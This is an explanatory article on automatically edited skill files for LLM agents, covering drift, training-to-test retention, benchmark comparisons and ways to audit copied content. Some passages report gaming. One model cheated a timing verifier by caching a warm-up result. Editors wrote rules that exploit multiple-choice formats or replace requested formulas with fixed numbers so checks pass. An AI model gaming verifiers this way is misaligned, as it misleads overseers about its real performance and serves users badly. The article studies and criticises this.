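An editor can include benchmark details even when told not to. Shi and colleagues tell their editor to avoid case-specific content, then test it on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on advanced mathematics. Three of the four rules in the final LiveMath file each cover one narrow topic. One is about circular averaging operators in the plane, which few other questions are likely to involve.

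The remaining LiveMath rule describes the benchmark instead of a single question. When a question asks for the strongest provable result and one option claims that a stronger result exists, the rule is to choose that option. This can raise the test score because the test questions share the format, but it would be of little use to a mathematician. Comparing training and test scores cannot reveal the problem, because the rule helps on both.

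### Small edits add up

A file can get worse over many rounds even when every edit looks reasonable. Fu and colleagues describe prompts that grow longer and narrower at the same time, and they combine the two in a measure of inefficiency:

$$I(p) = |p| \times (1 - \bar{s}(p))$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average relevance of its rules to the inputs it should handle, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a hypothetical prompt of 200 tokens with an average relevance of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 40. If an editor adds narrow rules until the prompt has 800 tokens and an average relevance of 0.3, the inefficiency rises to 560.

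Fu and colleagues use the formula to explain their aim but do not calculate it, because they cannot measure relevance directly. The formula also accounts only for the clutter that copying leaves behind, so a file that had collapsed to 122 tokens would get an excellent value. Their full objective also includes the error on the training tasks, which could show that useful content has been lost.

Shi and colleagues read the edit histories of their skill files and found three ways small edits do damage. They call the first case-specific drift, in which a rule keeps changing to suit the latest task. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, the editor revised a rule about numbers to keep units in answers such as 10 mg. It then changed the rule to drop units already given in the question, such as kg or %, and later revised it again for currency. Each time, the editor could not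 see which earlier tasks the old wording had served.

Skill-bloat drift is the accumulation of narrow rules. On SpreadsheetBench, an editor without access to the history ended with 50 rules, each based on a real failure. Some were for particular cells, such as P6:Q6, although Shi and colleagues' standard prompt forbids cell addresses.

In destructive-update drift, a later edit overwrites something useful. One spreadsheet rule gave the steps for calculating bonuses that depend on income tiers, including how to read currency amounts and apply each tier's limits. After a failure on a different kind of sum, the editor shifted the rule towards general advice to write working code instead of pseudo-code. The edit fixed the new failure and copied no details from the new task, but it lost a working procedure and weakened the bonus calculation.

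Shi and colleagues' acceptance gate can't catch these problems by itself, because it tests each rule by rerunning the same task that produced it. It keeps the rule if the weak model passes within three tries, so a rule about cell P6 can pass as easily as a rule about spreadsheets.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much harm bad entries do by deliberately adding harmful lessons to ACE's notes on FiNER. With one harmful lesson every five updates, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. With one in every update, it fell to 66.7%, below the 70.7% the model scored with no notes. Deliberately bad advice differs from copied details, and ACE can filter out entries that seem harmful, so the result is only a rough guide to how much harm copied details do. It suggests that an agent can ignore some clutter as long as enough good advice remains.

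Shi and colleagues' remedy is an edit history that only the editor can read. It records the old and new wording for every past change, the reason, and a link to the rollouts that prompted the change. Before acting on a new failure, the editor can open those rollouts and check what an existing rule is for. It then adds, revises or deletes a rule, or skips the lesson as too specific.

With the history, the editor split the shifting DocVQA rule into one rule to leave out units that the question already gives and another to keep currency symbols that appear in the document. It reduced the 50 spreadsheet rules to six and kept the advice about working code separate from the bonus calculation.

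Shi and colleagues also ran the whole method without access to the history, with these results on test tasks:

| Benchmark (test tasks) | No skill file | Without history | With history | Rules without history | Rules with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (1,400) | 68.1% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 17 | 15 |
| SpreadsheetBench (280) | 9.3% | 14.6% | 24.3% | 50 | 6 |
| DocVQA (374) | 86.9% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 9 | 9 |
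| LiveMath (124) | 22.4% | 27.4% | 54.8% | 5 | 4 |
| ALFWorld (134) | 30.6% | 85.1% | 86.6% | 4 | 4 |

By the same rough check as for the Skill-R1 scores, the history made a difference of 2.9 standard errors on SpreadsheetBench and 4.6 on LiveMath. The other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so another run could give somewhat different scores.

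The SpreadsheetBench results fit the account of drift best, since the file without the history was bloated and much less useful. The evidence from DocVQA is weaker because the whole difference there is seven questions out of 374, although its rule about units is the clearest example of a shifting rule.

The average score dropped from 66.8% to 58.7%, and LiveMath accounts for about two-thirds of that drop. The two LiveMath files had almost the same number of rules, so bloat cannot explain the difference in their scores, but the multiple-choice tip might. If the editor without the history never found the tip, or overwrote it, its score could be much lower even if the rest of its file was just as good.

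## How much of the gain from editing survives on new tasks?

In a controlled comparison of six methods, skill files that improved an agent's score on training tasks kept, on average, a little over half of that improvement on new tasks. Some files kept all of it, and a few made the agent perform worse than it did with no file. Other studies report files that still help when used with a different model, agent or benchmark. Most of those results come from the groups that built the methods.

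### Training gain, test gain and retention

Piao and colleagues compare each skill file $s$ with the same agent using no skill file, written $s_\varnothing$. Let $a_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the agent's average score on the training tasks with file $s$, and $a_{\text{test}}(s)$ its average score on the test tasks. In percentage points,

$$G_{\text{train}}(s) = 100\,[a_{\text{train}}(s) - a_{\text{train}}(s_\varnothing)]$$

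$$G_{\text{test}}(s) = 100\,[a_{\text{test}}(s) - a_{\text{test}}(s_\varnothing)]$$

$$\text{Retention}(s) = G_{\text{test}}(s) - G_{\text{train}}(s)$$

A file with a positive training gain is overfit if its retention is negative, and harmful if its test gain is negative.

EvoSkill's run on SpreadsheetBench has the worst retention among the files that gained in training:

| | Training tasks passed | Validation tasks passed | Test tasks passed |
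|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no skill file | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Agent with EvoSkill's final file | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Gain | 17.5 points | 0 points | 2.5 points |

After the edits, the agent solved seven more training tasks (a gain of 17.5 points) but one more test task (2.5 points), so retention is 2.5 − 17.5 = −15 points. The validation score did not improve.

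Retention is useful for judging how far a training score exaggerates the gain on new tasks, but it does not measure how much a user benefits. SkillOpt's file for the same benchmark has a retention of −12.5, almost as bad as EvoSkill's, but five times the test gain. A user is better off with the file that has the higher test gain.

Retention also makes sense only for files that gained in training. SkillOpt's harmful file for RBioBench lost 27.5 points on the training tasks and none on the clinical test tasks, so its retention there is +27.5. This is the highest retention in the comparison, although the file didn't help on any of the three sets of tasks.

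### Six methods on six benchmarks

Piao and colleagues compared six methods using the same model, agent and tasks. Four of them are SkillOpt, EvoSkill, Trace2Skill and GEPA. The fifth, SkillGen, revises a skill by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. The sixth is a baseline in which the model writes a file once and never changes it. Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from 2025, did the tasks and wrote all the files. Each method had at most 20 rounds. They withheld the test tasks until every method had chosen its final file.

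The six benchmarks were SpreadsheetBench, the two halves of RBioBench, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real code), HealthBench (answering clinicians' questions with a literature search) and SciVisAgentBench (drawing scientific visualizations). Testing six methods on each gave 36 results. The file raised the training score in 21 of them. The whole gain carried over to the test tasks in five of these 21, part of it in 13, and none of it in three.

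The average training gain of the 21 was 8.4 points and their average test gain was 4.5. The benchmarks differed a great deal:

| Benchmark | What is new in the test tasks | Files that gained in training | Their average training gain | Their average test gain | Kept all / part / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | The tasks; types of operation recur | 6 of 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 0 / 5 / 1 |
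| SWE-bench Verified | The code repositories | 6 of 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 0 / 5 / 1 |
| HealthBench | The medical specialties | 6 of 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| RBioBench Clinical | The tasks; R packages can recur | 1 of 6 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| RBioBench Omics | The tasks; R packages can recur | 1 of 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| SciVisAgentBench | The families of data | 1 of 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

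Only a third of the gain survived on SpreadsheetBench, where the same types of operation recur in training and test tasks, while over 90% survived on HealthBench, which tests on specialties absent from training. One might expect the opposite, since the SpreadsheetBench test tasks are closer to the training tasks. Perhaps advice about searching the literature and writing an answer applies to any specialty, while a spreadsheet task depends on its own columns and layout. Piao and colleagues consider six benchmarks too few to settle whether the distance between training and test tasks explains how much of the gain survives.

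Over 20 rounds of editing, test scores for both SkillOpt and EvoSkill rose along with training scores on SWE-bench and HealthBench, but lagged far behind them on SpreadsheetBench.

In ten of the 36 results, the agent scored lower on the test tasks with the skill file than without one. Only two of those ten files had raised the training score, GEPA's on SpreadsheetBench and Trace2Skill's on SWE-bench. Of the other eight, six had lowered it and two had left it unchanged, so most of the harm was not overfitting. A developer could have seen that these eight files didn't help by running the training tasks without them. Validation scores were a less reliable warning. On SciVisAgentBench, three files that lowered the test score had raised the validation score by about three points.

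### How much of this could be chance?

The test sets contain between 17 and 40 tasks, so one task moves a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The two RBioBench benchmarks share one training run, so the 36 results come from 30 files. With EvoSkill's RBioBench file, the agent solved one more of the 40 training tasks, one more of the 17 clinical test tasks and no more of the 23 omics test tasks. This file therefore counts in the comparison once as keeping its whole gain and once as keeping none. Its clinical result, a retention of +3.4, is the best of the 21.

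The worst retention is uncertain too. The rough check used for the Skill-R1 scores extends to retention by adding up the uncertainty of all four success rates:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.425 \times 0.575 + 0.600 \times 0.400 + 0.275 \times 0.725 + 0.300 \times 0.700}{40}} \approx 0.15$$

EvoSkill's result of −15 points on SpreadsheetBench is therefore about one standard error from zero. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that implies, because the agent attempted the same tasks with and without the file. If the file didn't make the agent fail any task it could already solve, the standard error would be about 6.5 points.

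The file that the model wrote once and never edited is a baseline for the edited files. It had a retention of −5 on both SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench, which editing can't explain. The cause could be chance, or test tasks on which written instructions help less. All six files on a benchmark also share one no-skill run, so a lucky or unlucky run shifts all six retention figures together.

On SWE-bench, the five edited files had retentions between −2.5 and −5, no worse than the unedited one, so these figures are no evidence that editing caused overfitting. SkillOpt, GEPA and EvoSkill lost between 12.5 and 15 points on SpreadsheetBench, clearly more than the unedited file. Piao and colleagues also found an instruction file for this benchmark that had fixed column names and a fixed output file.

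### SkillOpt's files with other models, agents and benchmarks

Yang and colleagues report much larger gains on new tasks. They developed SkillOpt files for seven models and, by default, kept 70% of each benchmark for the final test. With GPT-5.5 in plain chat, the average test score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%. The score rose from 41.8% to 80.7% on SpreadsheetBench and from 33.1% to 72.1% on OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents. SkillOpt beat or tied with the best rival in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. The results table contains only test scores, so it shows the gain on new tasks but not how much of the gain on the tasks used for editing survived.

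They then tested finished files in settings the files had not been optimized for. The last column of this table shows the gain from a SkillOpt file optimized directly for the new setting.

| Move | Benchmark | Gain from the moved file | Gain from a file made for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | +9.4 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | SpreadsheetBench | +3.0 | +19.0 |
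| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | +4.5 | +18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | +5.6 | +4.0 |
| Codex to Claude Code | SpreadsheetBench | +59.7 | +58.3 |
| Claude Code to Codex | SpreadsheetBench | +43.6 | +57.5 |
| Codex to Claude Code | LiveMath | +1.6 | +15.7 |
| Claude Code to Codex | LiveMath | +12.8 | +43.2 |

No moved file lowered a score, but the share of the gain that survived ranges from a tenth to all of it. Yang and colleagues highlight the first row, where the moved file achieved 82% of the gain available to the smaller model. In the second row, the same file achieved 16% of the gain available to an even smaller model. The smallest gain, 1.6 points on LiveMath, is about two questions.

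The moves between Codex and Claude Code on SpreadsheetBench are the most impressive, but the benchmark and its verifier stayed the same. Yang and colleagues describe a representative run on this benchmark in which the editor learned that when the verifier reads cell values, the agent should write calculated results as fixed numbers, even if the request mentions a formula. This rule raises scores in any harness, but a user who asked for a formula would get numbers that don't update when the data change. As with the multiple-choice tip for LiveMath, the problem cannot be detected from retention.

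Testing on a different benchmark is a better check. Yang and colleagues took a file developed on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, and used it on another such set, Omni-MATH. Scores rose by 3.7 points with GPT-5.4, 1.8 with GPT-5.4-mini and 1.3 with GPT-5.4-nano. They conclude that the file contains reusable mathematical procedure. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, but the gains are small. Without the file's gain on OlympiadBench, readers can't calculate what share of that gain survived.

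### From spreadsheets to Wikipedia tables

In *SkillGrad*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with spreadsheet skills. Their method edits a skill folder ten times, each time after four training tasks. The editor looks at failures and at tasks the agent failed with the original file but now passes, which helps it keep advice that works. A separate record tracks problems that recur across rounds, so the editor can make one general change instead of several fixes for single tasks.

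The tests of the final files used 120 new SpreadsheetBench tasks and 70 questions from WikiTableQuestions (WikiTQ), a benchmark about Wikipedia tables. One starting file came from a language model and the other from a public repository. The scores after editing are averages over three random choices of training tasks.

| | SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 | WikiTQ, GPT-5.4 | SpreadsheetBench, GPT-4.1 | WikiTQ, GPT-4.1 |
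|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 62.5% | 78.6% | 44.2% | 52.9% |
| Model-written file, unedited | 55.8% | 77.1% | 36.7% | 48.6% |
| The same file after SkillGrad | 71.1% | 82.4% | 54.2% | 73.7% |
| Downloaded file, unedited | 60.0% | 78.6% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| The same file after SkillGrad | 69.4% | 83.3% | 45.8% | 53.8% |

The agent scored higher with each edited file than with no file on both benchmarks, so editing on spreadsheets did not damage its work on Wikipedia tables. But the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues emphasize gains over the unedited files, most of which lowered the agent's scores. With GPT-4.1, editing the downloaded file raised the SpreadsheetBench score by 12.5 points, but that was only 1.7 points higher than the score with no file.

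On WikiTQ, GPT-5.4 answers about three more questions out of 70 with a file than without one. The exception is GPT-4.1 with the model-written file, which gains almost 15 questions, twice its gain on spreadsheets in percentage points. The file may have taught the weaker model general habits for reading tables.

Keeping a record of recurring problems and showing the editor successes as well as failures both seem to help. In a single run with GPT-5.4, the full method scored 72.5% on the spreadsheet test. The score fell to 65.8% (eight fewer tasks) without the record and to 68.3% (five fewer tasks) when the editor saw only failures.

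### Edits to the whole harness

The editing loop can also change other parts of the harness. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested how far such changes carry over. Their tasks give an agent several hours to improve a piece of software or a model. A verifier scores the result on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.8 edited the harness of an agent that ran on the model LongCat-2.0, using three tasks about speeding up computer systems. After four rounds, Li and colleagues froze the harness and tried it in four settings:

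| Setting | Change in average score over three runs |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used for editing | +0.12 |
| The other system tasks, same model | +0.06 |
| System tasks, with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Other families of tasks | No clear gain |

Half of the gain survived on similar tasks, and none was visible on different ones. Yet the edits contained no task details, only instructions for the agent to find out what the verifier rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore its best version before finishing. Advice can therefore look general and still help only with the kind of task it was developed on. Li and colleagues, who describe the experiment as preliminary, suggest that a more varied set of starting tasks would help.

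In a second experiment, each of seven models wrote down lessons from one task and then used them on other tasks in the same family. The changes in average score ranged from −0.017 to +0.093, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most. Its lessons were about checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none.

More specific lessons caused trouble. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds adding a cache, a store of earlier results, to a task whose inputs hardly ever repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to cheat the verifier by calculating an answer during the warm-up and returning the stored copy during the timed run. This raised its best score on that task by 0.62 without making the calculation any faster.

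Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, report better transfer with a method that bans edits tied to particular tasks. The method raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds. This appears to be a gain on the tasks used for editing, since they treat the held-out tasks as a separate test. They say the edited harness also works well on those held-out tasks and with other models. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which edited harnesses did poorly when the editing and test tasks didn't overlap.

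### What SkillBoost's gap table shows

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBoost*, found large losses for SkillOpt. They ran SkillOpt, Trace2Skill and their own method, SkillBoost, with five models on four benchmarks, including BFCL-v4, a test of calling software tools. For each final file they subtracted the training score from the test score. The averages over the five models are:

| Benchmark | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill | SkillBoost |
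|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | −5.9 | −9.8 | −0.4 |
| BFCL-v4 | −5.9 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| LiveMath | −16.0 | −11.6 | +0.1 |
| ALFWorld | −3.2 | −7.8 | +0.2 |
| All 20 results | −7.8 | −9.5 | −0.1 |

SkillOpt and Trace2Skill had a negative gap in all 20 cases. Lin and colleagues treat any negative gap as overfitting, but harder test tasks can also cause one. Retention corrects for this, as a rearrangement of its formula shows:

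$$\text{Retention}(s) = 100\,[a_{\text{test}}(s) - a_{\text{train}}(s)] - 100\,[a_{\text{test}}(s_\varnothing) - a_{\text{train}}(s_\varnothing)]$$

The table gives only the first term, but the second is the same for two methods on the same tasks, so it cancels out when we subtract one method's retention from the other's. If all three methods used the same training and test tasks, SkillOpt's average retention was 7.7 points lower than SkillBoost's, although we don't know either figure by itself.

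A file with a large gap could still be useful. SkillOpt's largest gap, −26.7 points, was on LiveMath with Qwen-3.6-plus, but that file still raised the test score from 17.6% to 30.4%. With the same model on BFCL-v4, the gap was only −7.0 points, but the file lowered the test score from 50.7% to 31.3%. Its training score, 38.3%, was also well below the model's test score without the file. This looks like the harm that Piao and colleagues found most often, which came from files that were already bad in training. SkillOpt improved the test score in 18 of the 20 cases.

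Lin and colleagues also tested files that SkillBoost had developed with Claude Opus 4.6 on two other models. These files beat human-written ones in all eight tests, by 0.7 to 14.3 points. But human-written files are sometimes a weak standard. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.5% with the human-written file, 55.2% with no file and 55.5% with the SkillBoost file.

Some of the BFCL results are hard to interpret. For Kimi-K2.6 with SkillBoost, the main table has 34.7% and a later table has 20.8%, with no explanation of the difference.

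### Why the studies give different answers

SkillOpt raised test scores on SpreadsheetBench by 38.9 points in Yang and colleagues' plain-chat test with GPT-5.5, by 12.5 points in Piao and colleagues' comparison, and by 11.1 to 20.4 points in Lin and colleagues' tests.

Part of the difference may come from the editor. Piao and colleagues used the same model to do the tasks and edit the files, while Yang and colleagues normally used GPT-5.5 as the editor. When Yang and colleagues let two smaller models edit their own files, the gains were only 56% to 74% as large as with GPT-5.5 editing. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, GPT-5.4-nano gained 11.9 points with its own edits and 19.0 with GPT-5.5's.

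The choice of training tasks also affects measured retention. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that the agent had failed with the starting file. The starting score on these tasks is therefore zero, but some would pass on a second try even without edits. Measured from zero, the training gain would look very large and retention would be very low, even if the editor had copied nothing.

Each group also has an interest in the outcome, because it tested its own method. SkillOpt is best or tied in all 52 of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. SkillBoost is best in all 20 comparisons in Lin and colleagues' main table, SkillGrad is best in all of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, and Piao and colleagues' remedy is best on all six of their benchmarks. Researchers usually know how to set up their own method better than a rival's, so these results probably overstate the methods' advantage somewhat.

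The best evidence that edited files usually help on new tasks from the same benchmark comes from two studies, by Piao and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. SkillOpt improved the test score on four of six benchmarks in the first and in 18 of 20 cases in the second. These results deserve more weight because they go against the interest of both groups, who argue that methods like SkillOpt overfit.

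### Which conditions go with good transfer?

The clearest experimental evidence concerns the number of training tasks. Yang and colleagues kept the test tasks fixed and gave SkillOpt different amounts of training data:

| Share of training tasks used | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 81.0% | 47.5% | 59.1% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 86.1% | 73.5% | 64.8% |
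| 80% | 86.1% | 77.6% | 67.0% |
| 100% | 84.1% | 78.0% | 70.5% |

On SpreadsheetBench, most of the improvement came with the first fifth of the training tasks. SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, had little room to improve. These are test scores, so they show that more training tasks produce a better instruction file, but not that a larger share of the gain survives on new tasks.

Test gains are also larger with stronger editors, and they seem to depend more on keeping the same kind of task than on keeping the same model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some of the gain remained when the model changed, but none was visible when the task family changed. That comparison used only one edited harness. The mathematics and table-reading tests show that a file can help on a second benchmark, though in both cases the second benchmark was close in subject to the first.

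More rounds of editing may not help. SkillGrad's test score was 72.5% after ten rounds, when the editor had seen every training task once, and 70.0% after 13. The difference is three tasks, too few to show that the extra rounds did harm.

Piao and colleagues measured retention for many methods, but used only one model and ran each method once. Wang and colleagues repeated their runs but did not report training scores, and the large gains with GPT-5.5 were also reported without retention figures. It is therefore unknown whether a stronger editor copies less, or copies just as much and adds more good advice. None of the studies tested an edited file on requests from ordinary users, who might want a spreadsheet to keep the formula that SkillOpt's rule replaces with a number.

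## Can copied content be found by reading the file?

A reader who has the old version of the file and the training tasks can usually find copied names and lost code. Rules that are too broad are harder to spot, because they may share no words with the tasks that led to them. Reading the file requires no new rollouts and can expose faults that don't show up in the scores. For example, anyone who reads SkillOpt's rule about fixed numbers can see how it would fail a user who asked for a formula.

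### Compare, search, then sort the matches

The first step is to compare the new file with the old one and list the code, commands and steps that were removed, because missing text is harder to notice than copied text. The standard tool `diff` prints the removed and added lines. It also reports moved or reworded lines as removed, so the reviewer needs to check whether each instruction is still somewhere in the file.

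Next, collect strings from the training tasks: task identifiers, names of attached files, column names, people, places, numbers, expected answers, and sequences of about five words from the questions. Search the added lines for them, including lines in the description, scripts and reference documents. For a single file, three commands are enough:

```
diff old.md new.md | grep '^<'                # removed lines
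diff old.md new.md | grep '^>' > added.txt    # added lines
grep -n -i -F -f strings.txt added.txt        # added lines that match a training task
```

Here `strings.txt` holds one string per line. Leave out strings such as "5", which match almost everywhere, and look for short answers by eye.

The final step is to decide whether each matching line applies to the kind of task or only to one item. A line applies to the kind of task if it would still be right for another item of the same kind. How an agent would use the line also matters. An agent can learn from a name that the file labels as an example, but it may run the same name unchanged if the name appears in a command.

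### The two edited protein files

The untrained editor removed every line of the protein guide's original body, which alone is reason to reject the edit.

The search then finds text from both GAIA questions in both edited files, which Vishe and colleagues print in their appendix:

| Matching text | Untrained editor's file | Trained editor's file | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5wb7` | Example of a correct ID | File name in the program | One item |
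| 36-character task identifier | Example of an incorrect ID | Absent | One item |
| `Homework.mp3` | Twice | Absent | One item |
| `.mp3` | Several warnings | One note | Another kind of task |
| Biopython | Absent | Program and error message | This kind of task |

The search finds the task identifier only if the list includes the questions' records as well as their wording. The match for Biopython is a false alarm, because the protein question mentions this library but so would many other questions about protein files.

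A search alone would not distinguish the two files well, since both contain the protein's ID and the audio extension. Comparing them with the original does distinguish them, because only the trained editor kept a program. That program still needs a placeholder in place of `5wb7.pdb`, a change that takes a few seconds.

The search also misses some copied content. The audio question is about recommended reading for a calculus exam, but the untrained editor wrote about a professor "reading the recommended pages" and never used the word "calculus". Without the file name, a search for five-word sequences might have found nothing. The line that limits the trained editor's program to the first chain, `chain = chains[0]`, shares no text with the protein question, so only the comparison with the original reveals it.

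A search for copied strings can flag a helpful edit and miss a harmful one. Piao and colleagues compared two such edits on RBioBench. The helpful edit, from round 2, named `summary.csv`, which a search would flag if any training task used that file name. The harmful edit, from round 9, changed only ordinary words such as "when required", which a search for training strings would miss.

### An auditor with a clean context

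A language model can check the file for copied meaning as well as matching strings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind ACE, built such a reader into an editing loop in *SkillEvolver*. SkillEvolver is a skill file with instructions for an agent such as Claude Code on how to write a skill for one new task, using a few attempts at a training version of that task.

In each round, the editing agent writes four different plans, and four fresh agents each attempt the training task with one of them. Before the attempts start, the editing agent marks every concrete value in the task as invariant, meaning the same in all tasks of that kind, or parametric, meaning able to vary. For each parametric value, at least one plan must tell its agent to work the value out from the input instead of copying it. If that attempt succeeds, the editing agent can write down the method instead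 of the value.

The editing agent then compares the best attempts with the worst and patches the skill. It leaves out anything a model would probably already know, and its scripts must take their inputs from the current task.

The auditor then reviews the candidate skill in a separate session with a clean context. It sees the skill, the task instruction, the training data and the scored attempts, but not the validation data or the editor's reasoning. An editor that remembers why it wrote a line may not notice that the line is unclear or fits only one task, while a reader without that memory has to rely on the text. The auditor either accepts the candidate or returns a list of named faults for the editor to repair.

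The auditor works through this list, in which an asterisk marks the faults that always force a repair:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Framing* | A name or description that borrows a noun from the training task instead of naming the general operation |
| 2. Literals* | Training file names, field names, entities or numbers, even softened ones such as "typically < 2.5" |
| 2b. Script bloat | A script of over 200 lines, which is usually a complete solution to the training task |
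| 3. Untraceable | An order such as "never" that is neither common knowledge nor supported by any attempt |
| 4. Shape-bake* | A script that uses fixed columns, sheets or keys without checking what the input contains |
| 5. Coverage | A mechanical task for which the skill has no script |
| 6. X-ref* | Any string of four or more characters that matches a training file name, field or value |
| 7. Under-abstraction* | A rule that contains a parametric value and no instruction to work it out again |
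| 8. Primary-action hoisting* | A main script that comes after background text, so that agents may never run it |
| 9. Silent bypass* | A main script that no agent ran, when most attempts failed |

Check 6 is the plain text search, and `5wb7`, at four characters, is just long enough for it. Checks 2, 4 and 7 help sort the matches. Checks 8 and 9 concern good content that agents don't reach, which no search for copied text would find. None of the checks compares the new version of the file with the old one. The loop relies instead on patching the file, which keeps whatever the editor doesn't change.

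Zhang and colleagues tested the finished skills on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills, with Claude Opus 4.6 making five attempts per task:

| Skill | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Written in a single model call | 32.0% |
| Written by an automated version of Anthropic's skill-creator | 33.9% |
| Written by people | 43.6% |
| SkillEvolver, one round | 48.2% |
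| SkillEvolver, two rounds | 56.9% |

The test version of each task had different data and file names from the training version, so a skill that relied on a training file name would fail. SkillEvolver's lead over human-written skills comes from large gains on some tasks. Its skill was better on 24 tasks, equal on 38 and worse on 21.

How much the auditor contributed is unknown. The only comparison of SkillEvolver's parts tests one round against two, and both versions include an audit. The automated skill-creator scored lower, but its whole method of writing skills is different, so the gap doesn't isolate the auditor's effect either. Checks 8 and 9 also came from failures on two SkillsBench tasks that count towards the final score, so the list of checks may fit this benchmark somewhat better than others.

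Two of the case studies show how hard the auditor's job is. In one, the task was to fill in a court form, and the training version of the task used a medical intake form. The skill told the agent to fill in only the fields that the case description mentions. That works for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that the agent must tick "no" when the description doesn't mention them. The agent passed all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with this one. The rule copies no text from the training task, and the training attempts support it, so an auditor who had seen only the medical form had little reason to object. A second round of editing on the medical form made the rule firmer.

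The other task was about planning household actions. The first version of the skill had correct instructions, but its description didn't lead agents to open it. In the second version, the editor put the name of the SkillsBench task into the description. Agents then opened the skill in all five test attempts, and the score rose from 0% to 100%. A text search would flag that name, and check 1 looks for descriptions like this. The copied name helped because the test task had it too, so the score doesn't show whether an agent would open the skill for a planning problem from anywhere else.

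### Where guidance ends and a solution begins

Sorting the matches requires distinguishing guidance from a solution, and *SkillRevise* (2026) contains the most explicit distinction. Its method revises a model-written skill up to three times after the skill fails. With the revised skills, GPT-5.5 solved 53 of the 86 tasks in SkillsBench, up from 31 with no skill. Each revision was scored on the task that had prompted it, so this is a training score, and a skill that contained the answer would have done well. The developers therefore inspected the finished skills by hand.

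Their rule is that the editor may use anything visible in the current task while it works, including the verifier's error messages, but only reusable guidance may stay in the file:

| Kind of leakage | May not stay in the file | May stay |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Final answers, exact code patches, copied solution steps | Format checks, the order of work |
| Details of one task | Fixed paths, file names, identifiers, constants | Instructions to find the task's own files and formats |
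| Facts about the verifier | Hidden tests, expected outputs, guessed thresholds | Checks of format or tolerance, instructions to rerun a test |
| Overfitted repairs | A procedure that fits only the inspected task | A rule for a type of failure that works with other files and values |

A fifth category applies the same limits to the general repair principles that SkillRevise stores separately.

The developers looked at a sample of revised skills, revision records and stored principles from four benchmarks and found no direct answer leakage. They call the audit a qualitative safeguard and add that a verifier's error messages can still lead an editor to overfit to the visible checks.

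The finding would be stronger with a sample size, which the paper doesn't give. If a reader inspects $n$ randomly chosen files and finds no leak, the share of all files with a leak could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty clean files would leave room for leaks in 10% of the total, and 300 would leave room for 1%. The paper also doesn't explain how the developers chose the sample, so it may not have been random.

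Another count in *SkillRevise* suggests that details of single tasks did get into intermediate versions. The system recorded why each of 122 revisions was necessary. It gave overfitting or hard-coded values as the main fault in 2 and as an additional fault in 10, while 26 records had no fault type. Using different labels, it marked 54 of 208 diagnoses as "over-specificity" and 207 of 208 as "context pollution". The "context pollution" label was applied too widely to help find the bad files, and the large difference between 10 additional mentions and 54 shows how much such counts depend on definitions.

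### Judging finished files and single edits

Piao and colleagues tested whether a reader's opinion matches the test results. Their reader was a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only the skill and rated it from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 30% | Is it a reusable procedure, or does it hard-code details of particular tasks? |
| Applicability | 20% | Is it clear when and where each rule applies? |
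| Executability | 20% | Can an agent turn the instructions into actions? |
| Robustness | 20% | Does it prepare for failures without harmful rules for every task? |
| Clarity and efficiency | 10% | Is it short enough to follow without losing necessary detail? |

The instructions to the judge limited the generalizability rating of any file that presented task identifiers, answers or fixed layouts as general rules.

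They then compared all 126 pairs of finished files on the same benchmark to see whether the file with the higher rating also had the higher test score. It did in 108 pairs (86%). In 10 of the others the test scores were equal, so the judge was clearly wrong in only 8.

This result overstates how well the judge can tell ordinary skill files apart, because 36 of the pairs include GSO, Piao and colleagues' own method, which keeps a general guide to writing skills instead of a skill. Those pairs were probably easier to judge, since GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks and a guide that never names a file or a column suits the judge's criteria. Even if the judge was right about all 36, it was still right about 72 of the other 90, or 80%.

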